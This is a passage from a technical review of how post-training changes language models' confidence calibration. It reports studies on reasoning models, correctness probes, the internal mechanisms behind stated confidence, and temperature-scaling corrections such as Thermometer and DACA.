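| GLM-Z1 | 0.084 / 0.029 | 0.675 / 0.777 | 0.246 / 0.209 | 0.643 / 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 / 0.104 | 0.749 / 0.763 | 0.302 / 0.288 | 0.721 / 0.743 |

Higher accuracy does not explain these results. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than its instruction-tuned counterpart, even though it was less accurate (57% versus 64%). R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range of confidence levels, although it rarely gave one below 55%.

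The improvement in ECE depended on how the models expressed their confidence. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a number instead of a category, three of the four reasoning models had a higher ECE than their counterparts on NonambigQA, though one difference was only 0.001. All four still had a higher AUROC on both factual datasets. The reasoning models therefore outperformed their counterparts more consistently at ranking their answers than at choosing the right level of confidence.

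This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a correctness reward either. The instruction-tuned models are not always earlier checkpoints of the same training runs, and they have often had preference training. Some of the reasoning models were trained on another model's reasoning texts instead of with rewards.

### Separating longer reasoning from the reward

Yoon and colleagues provide good evidence that longer reasoning itself can improve calibration. Qwen3 uses the same weights with its thinking mode on or off, so any difference between the two modes comes from the reasoning, not from training. When the model expressed its confidence in verbal categories without numbers, turning thinking on reduced ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778.

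Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of slow reasoning, in which a model considered alternatives and checked its answer. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. The other two models also had lower ECE and higher AUROC on both factual sets. The models' weights didn't change, so a new reward could not have caused these improvements.

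One experiment tested which parts of the reasoning mattered by using GPT-4.1 to edit R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning texts and then having R1-Distill-Qwen answer again. Its accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at about 73% with the edited texts and was 70% with no reasoning.

| Reasoning text | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
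| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing expressions of doubt made the model more overconfident, but it still gave lower confidence to many wrong answers. Removing alternatives and backtracking made it both more overconfident and worse at giving wrong answers lower confidence. Alternatives therefore seem to help the model judge its answer, although the edited text kept only material that supported the answer, so it also lost any evidence against it. Making reasoning models write more by adding "Wait" did not consistently improve calibration.

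The evidence about the reward is weaker. The Tulu comparison shows that RLVR can reduce abstention, and the Qwen3-8B experiment shows that RLVR can make stated confidence less informative on mathematics problems. In that experiment, the model ran with its thinking mode off and a limit of 3,000 tokens per response, so it may have had less chance to benefit from long reasoning.

Yoon and colleagues' results also allow a comparison they don't discuss, between R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and OR1-Preview, which Skywork made by training the first model further with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. Both models reason at length. OR1-Preview had a lower ECE on four of the six sets and a higher ECE on the two factual sets. Its Brier score was better on five sets, and its AUROC was lower on both mathematics sets but higher on the other four. Most of the differences are small,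 and each set had only 1,000 questions. Still, they suggest that a correctness reward does not erase the benefits of long reasoning, even if it harms calibration on some tasks.

The findings on abstention and stated confidence can therefore both be true. Kirichenko and colleagues checked whether models declined to answer but did not ask them to rate their confidence, whereas Yoon and colleagues asked for a rating and used questions that had answers. Long reasoning may produce useful information about a model's chance of being right, but rewarding only correct answers does not train the model to report that information unprompted. The doubts in the reasoning texts and the success of the system prompt both fit this explanation.

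Neither study asked reasoning models for their confidence on unanswerable questions. A model that invented a weight for the dog might report low confidence in the dose when asked, or it might treat the invented weight as given, check the arithmetic and report that it was almost certain. The large calibration errors of reasoning systems on Humanity's Last Exam show that asking a model for its confidence does not always reveal its mistakes.

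## Evidence from inside the model

Reasoning models often leave the doubts in their reasoning out of their final answers. Something similar could happen in post-trained models that write no reasoning. Their activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token, might still differ between answers likely to be right and answers likely to be wrong, even if their token probabilities and stated confidence no longer reflect the difference. Alternatively, post-training might have removed the difference from the activations too. Developers can try to read out the information or train the model to report it if it is still there, but they have to teach the model to tell these answers apart again if it is gone.

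Researchers have to compare a base model with its own post-trained version to find out which has happened. Only four of the studies described below do this. The others examine post-trained models alone, so they can show what information those models contain but not what post-training removed.

### How a correctness probe works

To train a correctness probe, researchers have a model answer questions with known answers and mark each answer right or wrong. They record the activations h at one layer and one token, then fit a weight for each activation, w, and a constant, b, so that

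P(answer is right) = σ(w · h + b)

matches the marks as closely as possible, where σ is the logistic function. They then test the probe on answers that they kept out of the fitting.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained such probes on five open instruction-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. Kale used 1,800 questions for each of three subjects, with 60% for training. Each model was asked for its confidence before and after it answered, and Kale trained separate probes for the two stages. The table compares the best probe with the model's verbalized confidence on the same test questions.

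| Measure | Factual recall | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, before answering | −0.18 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| ECE, after answering | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| AUROC, before answering | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| AUROC, after answering | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.15 |

The gains in AUROC are more informative than the lower ECE. The probe was trained on answers labeled right or wrong, so it could lower ECE by adjusting the overall level of confidence, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A uniform adjustment cannot raise AUROC, so the activations must have contained information that the stated confidence did not express.

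Probes were usually best calibrated in the middle layers, around layers 16 to 24, and often worse in the last ones. Kale also tried non-linear probes, but linear ones consistently performed best. This makes the result easier to interpret, because a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the model's activations, while a large network trained on them could learn to evaluate the answers itself.

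Kale also trained a predictor on activations from before the answer to reproduce the output of the post-answer probe. The predictor recovered much of the improvement in calibration, so much of the useful information is available before the model starts to answer. Some of that information may simply be about the question's difficulty.

### What a successful probe does and does not establish

A probe can predict whether an answer is correct without detecting anything like self-knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models wrote conclusions and two other language models judged them. For a 4-billion-parameter model, a probe on the activations predicted strict correctness with an AUROC of 0.818. Using ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, gave an AUROC of 0.947. When the models failed, they usually wrote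 fragments, so most errors were easy to recognize from the text.

The method of marking answers can also create a false signal. When the researchers marked answers by matching keywords, the probe reached 0.856, but those marks depended partly on the wording. Activations from before the answer did no better. Four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe when the researchers applied them to a different set of questions.

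*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with several methods that read the same text. The model, which passes its activations through the same layers several times, answered 599 logic questions. Using the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the answer, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies, but it did not beat a language model fine-tuned to read the text. Some signal remained in comparisons between two answers to the same question, where question difficulty cannot explain it.

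Even a probe that beats every such baseline shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Where stated confidence comes from

A model could compute its confidence only when a user asks for it, or it could compute it while answering and store the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on trivia questions with Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained model from Google. Their prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to choose a confidence category. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the activations at the line break cannot reflect the request that follows.

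The researchers first tried steering, adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. They calculated the vector from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding it at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect there was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, just before the model states its confidence, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

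They then tested whether the line break is sufficient and whether it is necessary. When they replaced the activations of the answer tokens with averages, the stated confidence fell to the lowest category, and restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought part of it back. In the opposite test, an ablation, they left the answer intact and replaced the activations at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases, which partly disrupted the stated confidence.

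These results could still mean that the line break stores the content of the answer instead of a confidence level. To test this, the researchers moved the line break's activations from one question to another. Moving activations from a low-confidence case to a high-confidence case lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two cases with similar confidence had no such effect.

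The last experiment traced the signal by blocking some tokens from drawing on others. With a short prompt, cutting the link from the final colon to the line break changed the first token of the stated confidence in about 21% of cases, against about 10% for a control link. Cutting the colon's links to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored signal, but the partial effects suggest it has other routes too.

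These experiments also show why a probe alone is weak evidence that the model uses the information the probe finds. The researchers could decode both correctness and stated confidence from several tokens where steering had no effect.

The stored signal contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. This may be why a training reward can change one kind of confidence without changing the other. Despite the extra information, stated confidence was no more accurate than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

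Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, ablating the line break alone had little effect, apparently because the reasoning text also carried the signal. They did not test base models, so post-training may have created the mechanism, altered it or left it unchanged.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small set of components in the middle and later layers of two instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama. At least 80% of these components were the same from one question set to another. A model could therefore form a reasonable signal in its earlier layers and inflate it before the output. That would fit the hypothesis that the information survives post-training, but the two papers studied different models, and neither showed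 an accurate signal becoming inflated within a single model.

### Whether confidence affects what the model does

A model that used its confidence to guide its behavior would decline to answer when its confidence was low. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They converted SimpleQA questions to multiple choice with four options, recorded each model's confidence, then asked the questions again with a fifth option to abstain.

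Steering the activations of Gemma 3 27B also changed how often it abstained on a set of 500 questions. It abstained on 28.2% of them without steering, 66.5% at the strongest setting towards low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence.

This large effect is less decisive than it looks because the steering vector may encode a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. The researchers made the vector by contrasting cases in which the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with cases in which the gap was small. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving between abstaining and answering. But the model always chose the most probable option, so that movement is nearly the same as the change in behaviour it is supposed to explain.

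Another result avoids this problem. Researchers recorded the confidence that four models, including GPT-4o, stated before they had the option to abstain. In all four, stated confidence helped predict when the model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities and question difficulty. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the decision to abstain draws on some of the same information as stated confidence.

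The models' confidence predicted correctness poorly. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, up from 64% when it had to answer everything. In Gemma, a probe on the activations just before the answer had an AUROC of 0.59 for correctness, slightly below the 0.62 for token probabilities. The probe that Damani and colleagues used as a baseline in their reinforcement-learning experiments also distinguished correct from incorrect answers only weakly. Kale's better results show that probes can recover useful information from some models and tasks, but developers cannot assume that a model's activations always contain an accurate confidence estimate.

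### Base models and their post-trained versions

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their SFT-only and fully post-trained versions. They gave the models simple true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in. The average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones gives a "truthfulness direction". This direction was very similar before and after post-training, and the direction from a base model could also steer the post-trained version.

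They also copied activations for true statements from one version of a model into another that was reading a false statement. Copying from the base model into the post-trained one almost always moved its judgement towards "true", but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training thus seems to have added new representations of facts while leaving the old ones usable.

This favours the view that the model retains the information rather than losing it, but the evidence concerns statements that the researchers wrote. A model could keep a good representation of whether Seattle is in France and still lose information about which of its own trivia answers are guesses.

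Du and colleagues also examined whether entropy neurons caused the post-trained models' higher confidence. These neurons control how widely a model spreads its probability across tokens, without favouring any particular token. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, so a change in which neurons control this spread does not explain the difference in confidence.

The most relevant comparison is in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026). Yeom, Sok and colleagues trained probes on base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama models to predict whether an answer would be correct, using activations from just before its first token. The probes' AUROC was about 0.08 higher in the instruction-tuned versions. If post-training had erased the information about correctness, the probes should have done worse.

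But each probe predicted the errors of its own version of the model, so the two probes had different tasks. A base model may miss an easy question because it continues the prompt in an odd way, which is hard to predict from the question. If instruction tuning removes such errors, the remaining ones may depend more on the question's difficulty and be easier to predict, even if the model contains no better information about its reliability.

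*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared the most models: 15 base models of 1 to 13 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers trained a linear probe at every layer, but they trained it to predict human uncertainty. They measured this uncertainty by how widely a group of older adults had spread their answers over four options on 421 general-knowledge questions.

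In nearly every model, the probes tracked this disagreement better in the middle and later layers than in the early ones, and the best layer tracked it better than any output measure. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation was about 0.6 inside the model and at most 0.32 in the output. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, instruction tuning made the output less similar to human uncertainty and less well calibrated, but some measures of calibration improved when the models wrote their own answers.

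Information about which questions divide people therefore remains in the activations of instruction-tuned models. But base models' outputs also contained less of this information than their activations did, so post-training did not create the gap between activations and output. The probes do not test whether a model retains information about its own errors, because people may disagree on a question that a particular model usually answers correctly.

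None of these comparisons tests a correctness probe on a single model after each stage of SFT, preference training and RLVR. They make it unlikely that training completely destroys the model's internal signal of correctness, but a partial loss at one stage could have gone unnoticed.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model can retain knowledge and still make confident mistakes. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for errors on questions a model could already answer. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave the right one in all six attempts after three solved examples, then asked the question again with other ordinary prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

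Such errors occurred on about 4% to 14% of known questions, depending on the model and prompt. To check that the models contained the knowledge, the researchers steered their activations towards those of correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions but only 5% to 7% of those on questions the models had never answered correctly.

Simhi and colleagues then counted how many of the model's errors on known questions were high-certainty. They used three measures of certainty: the probability of the first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Between 9% and 43% of the errors were high-certainty. The table shows the percentages for Mistral 7B, first for the base model and then for the instruction-tuned one.

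| Measure of certainty | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6 / 22.4 | 39.6 / 28.7 |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1 / 21.8 | 42.1 / 27.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2 / 22.8 | 20.0 / 31.2 |

Instruction tuning raised the share in four of the six cases and lowered it in the other two. This mixed result may be due to how the researchers defined high certainty. They chose the cutoff that best separated a model's errors from its correct answers, so a model that is more confident about everything gets a higher cutoff. The change is clearer on a fixed scale. About 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned model.

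Methods that use certainty to decide when a model should abstain worked well on errors in general but missed many high-certainty errors. Probes on the activations lost much less of their effectiveness on these errors. The activations of both base and instruction-tuned models can thus contain signs of an error that are missing from the output.

Yeom and colleagues studied how a model begins such an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin the right one. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint", "St" and another possible beginning had a combined probability of about 0.50, but the model produced "Mos", the beginning of a wrong answer, because that was the most probable single token, at 0.31.

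In nine instruction-tuned models, the tokens that could begin the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of errors, and this share rose with model size. It probably overstates how often the models had learned the answer. In about 80% of these cases, the model began with a suitable token and then went wrong, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" may have come from "Adam Levine" rather than the right answer. The remaining cases, in which the first token was wrong, made up only 3% to 10% of all errors.

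In those cases, the wrong first token had an average probability of about 0.30 in base models of every size. In the instruction-tuned versions, the average rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. The largest Qwen model is from an older generation than the others, but the Llama results follow the same pattern. Instruction tuning therefore made the larger models put more probability on the token they chose, even when it was wrong and the right answer still had a substantial probability.

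## Trials of correction after training

If post-training mainly inflates confidence, developers may be able to correct it without changing the model's weights, by keeping its answers and adjusting only the probabilities attached to them. The most common adjustment is temperature scaling.

### Fitting a temperature

Let zᵢ be the log-probability of option i. Temperature scaling replaces each option's probability with

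pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. The developer collects held-out questions with known answers and chooses the T that minimizes the average logarithmic score,

−(1/N) Σₙ log p(right answer to question n, at temperature T)

The most probable option is the same at every temperature, so accuracy does not change.

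With two options, dividing the log-probabilities by a temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. At T = 2.5, the odds fall to 99^0.4, or about 6.3 to 1, a probability of about 0.86. If a model gave its preferred answer a probability of 0.99 on every question and was right 86% of the time, the fitted temperature would be about 2.5, because the logarithmic score is proper. If the model was right only 80% of the time, the fitted temperature would be about 3.3.

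When confidence varies between questions, a single temperature has to compromise. For two-option questions, the fitted temperature satisfies

Σₙ Lₙ × (pₙ − aₙ) = 0

where Lₙ is the log-odds of the favoured answer before scaling, pₙ is its probability after scaling, and aₙ is 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Overconfidence on some questions can therefore cancel underconfidence on others, leaving neither group calibrated.

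*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes this fitted temperature from the "temperature" setting in many language model products, which users adjust by hand to make the text more or less varied. Raising that setting to 2.5 would make a model choose improbable tokens more often. The calibration method can change the reported probability without affecting text generation.

### One temperature for an RLHF model

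In a quick experiment in their 2022 paper, Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF versions of their own base models, trained to be helpful and harmless, were very poorly calibrated. Using a temperature of T = 2.5 for every task largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. One would expect this if training had mostly raised the odds of every answer to the same power. The paper also cites earlier work in which RLHF models had gender bias scores very similar to those of a base model run at a lower temperature.

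They showed the improvement as calibration curves, without ECE values, and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature could not correct. Their result is therefore evidence about one early training recipe, and a single temperature has worked less well in later tests on other models.

### Why one temperature often fails

He and colleagues estimated the best temperature for Llama-2-Chat 70B on each of their seven tasks. It ranged from 1.25 on OpenbookQA, a set of common-sense questions, to 3.62 on CivilComments, where the model identified toxic comments. On a two-option question, the first temperature would lower a probability of 0.99 to about 0.97, and the second to 0.78.

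Applying T = 2.5 to all 57 MMLU subjects raised ECE in 15 of them, including all 11 where it had been below 0.10. In jurisprudence, ECE rose from 0.072 to 0.235, but in professional law it fell from 0.313 to 0.077. A temperature high enough for the most overconfident subjects probably made the model underconfident in the others.

A temperature fitted to one kind of text may also fail on another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* compares temperatures fitted on Alpaca's general instructions with those fitted on multiple-choice questions like the ones in the test. The table shows ECE on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three similar sets.

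| Model | Uncorrected | Fitted on Alpaca | Fitted on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu version | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The two fits used test sets of different sizes (3,000 and 2,000 questions), but the difference for Llama is far too large to be explained by that. Temperature scaling worked well for all four models when the developer had labelled questions of the right kind, but it made calibration worse for two of them when the developer didn't.

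### Predicting a temperature for each token or task

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) suggest one reason general instructions are poor data for fitting a temperature. Only a few tokens in an ordinary response state an answer or a fact, so the other tokens largely determine the fitted temperature. They therefore added a single transformer layer that takes the model's final activations and predicts a separate temperature for each token.

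They trained this network on a version of Alpaca with responses written by GPT-4. When the language model's most probable token matched the text, the loss was ordinary cross-entropy. When it didn't match, the loss pulled the probabilities towards a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. This lowers confidence more than cross-entropy would, because the right token is usually much more probable than an average token even when it isn't the model's first choice. For Llama-2-Chat 7B on MMLU, the new loss reduced ECE to 0.125, compared with 0.226 for the same network trained with cross-entropy alone.

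The table gives ECE without correction, then with a single temperature, then with adaptive temperatures. Both corrections used the same training data.

| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 0.298 / 0.270 / 0.125 | 0.221 / 0.187 / 0.069 | 0.507 / 0.492 / 0.197 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 0.228 / 0.175 / 0.092 | 0.150 / 0.065 / 0.061 | 0.484 / 0.443 / 0.192 |
| Qwen-Chat 7B | 0.141 / 0.093 / 0.050 | 0.272 / 0.269 / 0.254 | 0.372 / 0.313 / 0.165 |

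Adaptive temperatures had the lowest ECE on these question sets in all nine cases, although the training data was unrelated to the tests. On TriviaQA, the advantage was small in two cases, and for Llama-2-Chat 13B the single temperature had a better Brier score (0.185 compared with 0.200). On TruthfulQA, the models were wrong about two-thirds of the time or more, which makes it easier to improve calibration by strongly lowering confidence.

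In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) predicted one temperature for each task. Their small network takes the model's activations for a question and outputs a number, and the task's temperature is the average of these numbers over its questions. Training the network requires labelled questions from other tasks, but a new task needs only unlabelled ones. To test the network on MMLU, they trained it on 56 subjects and applied it to the remaining one, repeating this for every subject. The table shows the average results for Llama-2-Chat 7B.

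| Correction | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.191 |
| One temperature fitted on the other subjects | 0.119 | 0.166 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.162 |
| Temperature fitted on the subject's own test answers | 0.062 | 0.161 |

The last row is a best case because it uses the test answers, which a developer would not have. Thermometer reduced ECE in every subject and came close to that best case. In these tests, fitting a temperature directly to a subject worked better than Thermometer only once about 30 labelled questions from that subject were available. But a single temperature fitted on the other subjects gave most of the improvement in the Brier score, and Thermometer was not clearly better than that method on the more varied tasks in BIG-bench.

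The ECE of the same model, Llama-2-Chat 7B, fell much less in Xie and colleagues' test of a single temperature, from 0.298 to 0.270. They calculated ECE over all subjects together instead of averaging it by subject, so the values are not directly comparable. Even so, the difference suggests that a temperature transfers much better between exam subjects than from general instructions to exams.

Shen and colleagues also tested written answers by asking the model whether its own response was correct and adjusting the probability of "Yes". This reduced average ECE on six sets of questions from 0.127 to 0.065. A temperature fitted on other sets did almost as well, at 0.071. A Thermometer trained on the 7-billion-parameter model also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, so developers would not need to train a new one for each size.

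### Using the base model as a reference

He and colleagues looked for a correction that would work with only five labelled examples per task. Five answers are too few to estimate a model's accuracy reliably. If all five are right, the logarithmic score keeps improving as the temperature falls towards zero, so fitting the temperature makes the model more confident.

A base model provides more information per question, because it assigns a probability to every option. If the base model assigns option A a probability of 0.8 on a two-option question and the post-trained model assigns it 0.99, a temperature of about 3.3 lowers the post-trained model's probability to 0.8. He and colleagues chose the temperature that minimized the average KL divergence from the base model's probabilities to the post-trained model's rescaled probabilities.

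They arranged the five examples in every possible order, which gives 120 prompts, and used only the final question in each. That question follows four solved examples, when the base model is best calibrated. The fit does not use the answer to the final question, but the prompts need answers to the examples before it.

The table shows results for Llama-2-Chat 70B, calculated from the published values for the 57 MMLU subjects, with each subject weighted equally.

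| Correction | Average ECE | Subjects where ECE rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | – |
| Temperature fitted on five labelled examples | 0.150 | 23 |
| T = 2.5 for every subject | 0.112 | 15 |
| Temperature matched to the base model | 0.096 | 8 |

Matching the base model gave the lowest average ECE, though a fixed temperature of 2.5 did nearly as well without any examples. Matching was the only method that improved calibration on all seven tasks, but it depends on the base model being well calibrated.

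### Fitting only where the two models agree

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fitted the temperature without labels. They used the same KL divergence, but only on questions where both models chose the same answer. They call the method disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA).

Questions on which the two models favour different answers would bias the fitted temperature. Suppose the base model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, while the post-trained model gives B 0.95. Raising the temperature moves the post-trained model's probability for B towards 0.5, but never down to the base model's 0.4. Every increase therefore brings the two models closer, so the best temperature for this question is infinite. Enough questions like this would raise the single temperature fitted to all the questions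 and make the post-trained model underconfident on the rest.

Luo and colleagues state this result for any number of options k, whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability below 1/k. It holds for two options but is too strong for more. Suppose the post-trained model gives A 0.73, B 0.27, and C and D about 0.00003 each, while the base model gives A 0.2 and B 0.8. The disagreement still raises the best temperature, but only to about 3, because flattening the probabilities further would give too much to C and D, which have zero probability under the base model.

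Another problem is that the base model's 0.6 is its estimate of the probability that A is right, which doesn't reflect anything the other model learned in post-training. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the post-trained model is right 60% of the time and the base model 30%. If the post-trained model copied the confidence of a perfectly calibrated base model on every question, it would be underconfident by 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.06 overall.

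When the two models give the same answer, they are right equally often, so the base model's confidence is a reasonable target for the post-trained model's. Fitting only on these questions can still introduce smaller errors. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, so even a base model that is calibrated overall may be underconfident on them. The fitted temperature also applies to questions where the models disagree, and the post-trained model's answers to those are probably less reliable.

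In practice, the method worked about as well as fitting a temperature with labels. The table shows average ECE over the 57 MMLU subjects.

| Post-trained model | Uncorrected | DACA | Fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

The labelled fit used only MMLU's small validation set for each subject, so these results don't show that a developer with many labels could do without them.

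The reference can be a base model other than the model's own. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, using the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the reference reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070, and using two smaller base models reduced it to about 0.08. The method also worked with P(True) on open-ended questions, reducing the ECE of the post-trained Qwen2.5 32B on TruthfulQA from 0.310 to 0.052.

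Luo and colleagues also corrected Llama 3.1 8B models that the research institute Ai2 had released after successive stages of training. The table shows results on MedMCQA before and after correction.

| Training | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 / 0.046 | 0.237 / 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 / 0.054 | 0.282 / 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 / 0.060 | 0.282 / 0.212 |

In this lineage, DPO made calibration considerably worse after SFT, and RLVR made it barely any worse. After correction, the three models had nearly the same Brier score, so DPO seems to have raised confidence on these questions without removing much information about which answers were right. However, a gain in accuracy could have hidden some loss of this information, since the Brier score reflects both.

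### Successors and a negative result

Leaving out every question on which the models disagree also discards some that may be useful. *SupportCal* (2026) keeps these questions but weights them by how strongly the base model supports the post-trained model's answer and whether other reference models also support it. Questions on which the models agree keep their full weight, and the fit still targets only the model's own base version. *BaseCal* (2026) also uses the base model but works from activations, which contain more information than the output probabilities.

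Other evidence casts doubt on using the base model as a reference for reasoning models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports tests of five Qwen3 models on mathematics, science and trivia questions. The researchers had each base model assign a probability to the post-trained model's answer, with and without the reasoning that led to it. These probabilities performed worse than sampling confidence for every model and question set.

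This is consistent with the results on MMLU and MedMCQA, where the models chose a letter without reasoning first. A base model that sees only the question may be unable to estimate whether an answer is correct if reaching it took many steps. If the model also sees the reasoning, the probability it assigns to the answer may mainly reflect which answer the reasoning supports.

### What rescaling cannot change

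On two-option questions, scaling with a single temperature preserves the order of the confidences, so AUROC cannot improve. For example, if a model gives 0.99 to both right and wrong answers, scaling that lowers 0.99 to 0.86 will do so for both.

The order can change when there are more options. Suppose the answer to one question has a probability of 0.70, with the rest split equally among three alternatives, and the answer to another has 0.60, with the rest on a single alternative. At T = 2.5, the first falls to 0.42 and the second to 0.54. AUROC can therefore rise or fall, but the temperature is not fitted to improve it. Adaptive methods can also reorder answers by giving them different temperatures. The main results for these methods are calibration errors and Brier scores, which do not show directly whether the ranking improved.

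Luo and colleagues report that answers above a fixed confidence threshold were more accurate after correction. This could happen even if the ranking of answers by confidence did not improve, because lowering an overconfident model's probabilities leaves fewer answers above the threshold, usually the ones it was already most confident about.

All these methods also need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces withhold, and some need its activations. The method from He and colleagues also needs the base model, although Luo and colleagues' results with GPT-4o show that another developer's base model can sometimes take its place. A developer who can see only text can still change the prompt, for example by attributing the answer to the user.

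Correcting token probabilities does not change what the model writes. A system could return a well-calibrated probability of 0.6 to the calling program while its text to the user still expresses certainty.

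## Trials of supervised training for calibrated confidence

Developers can change how a model states its confidence by training it on examples that pair each answer with a suitable confidence level. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) tried this with GPT-3 in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. To their knowledge, they were the first to show a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words.

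### Building a target for confidence

Each training example needs a target confidence, which the developer has to estimate. One way is to have the model answer the same question many times and use the fraction of answers that match the reference answer. If 14 of 20 answers are right, the target is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 100 answers, the standard error falls to about 5 points. This target differs from sampling confidence, which measures only how often the answers agree with each other, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times has a sampling confidence of 100% but a target of 0%.

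This target is the same for every answer to a question. Suppose the 14 right answers are "Jefferson" and the 6 wrong ones are "Monroe". If the developer labels all 20 examples with 70%, the labels are calibrated on average, but they give the model no reason to be more confident in Jefferson than in Monroe.

To avoid this, a developer can mark each answer right or wrong and train the model to predict the mark. Because cross-entropy is a proper loss, the model can learn the right probability for a group of similar answers even though every label is either "True" or "False". This doesn't work when the model states its confidence as a number. If the examples showed "100%" after right answers and "0%" after wrong ones, a model that always wrote the more probable label would write "100%" for the whole group whenever more than half of the answers were right.

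### GPT-3 on arithmetic

Lin and colleagues used GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question as the target confidence for all its answers of that type. They divided addition and subtraction problems into about 100 types, mainly by the number of digits and the number format, and measured accuracy on 100 questions of each type. These targets are easy to calculate but crude, because right and wrong answers of the same type get the same confidence. In one example, the correct answer to "What is 7 less than 58?", 51, has a target confidence of 44%.

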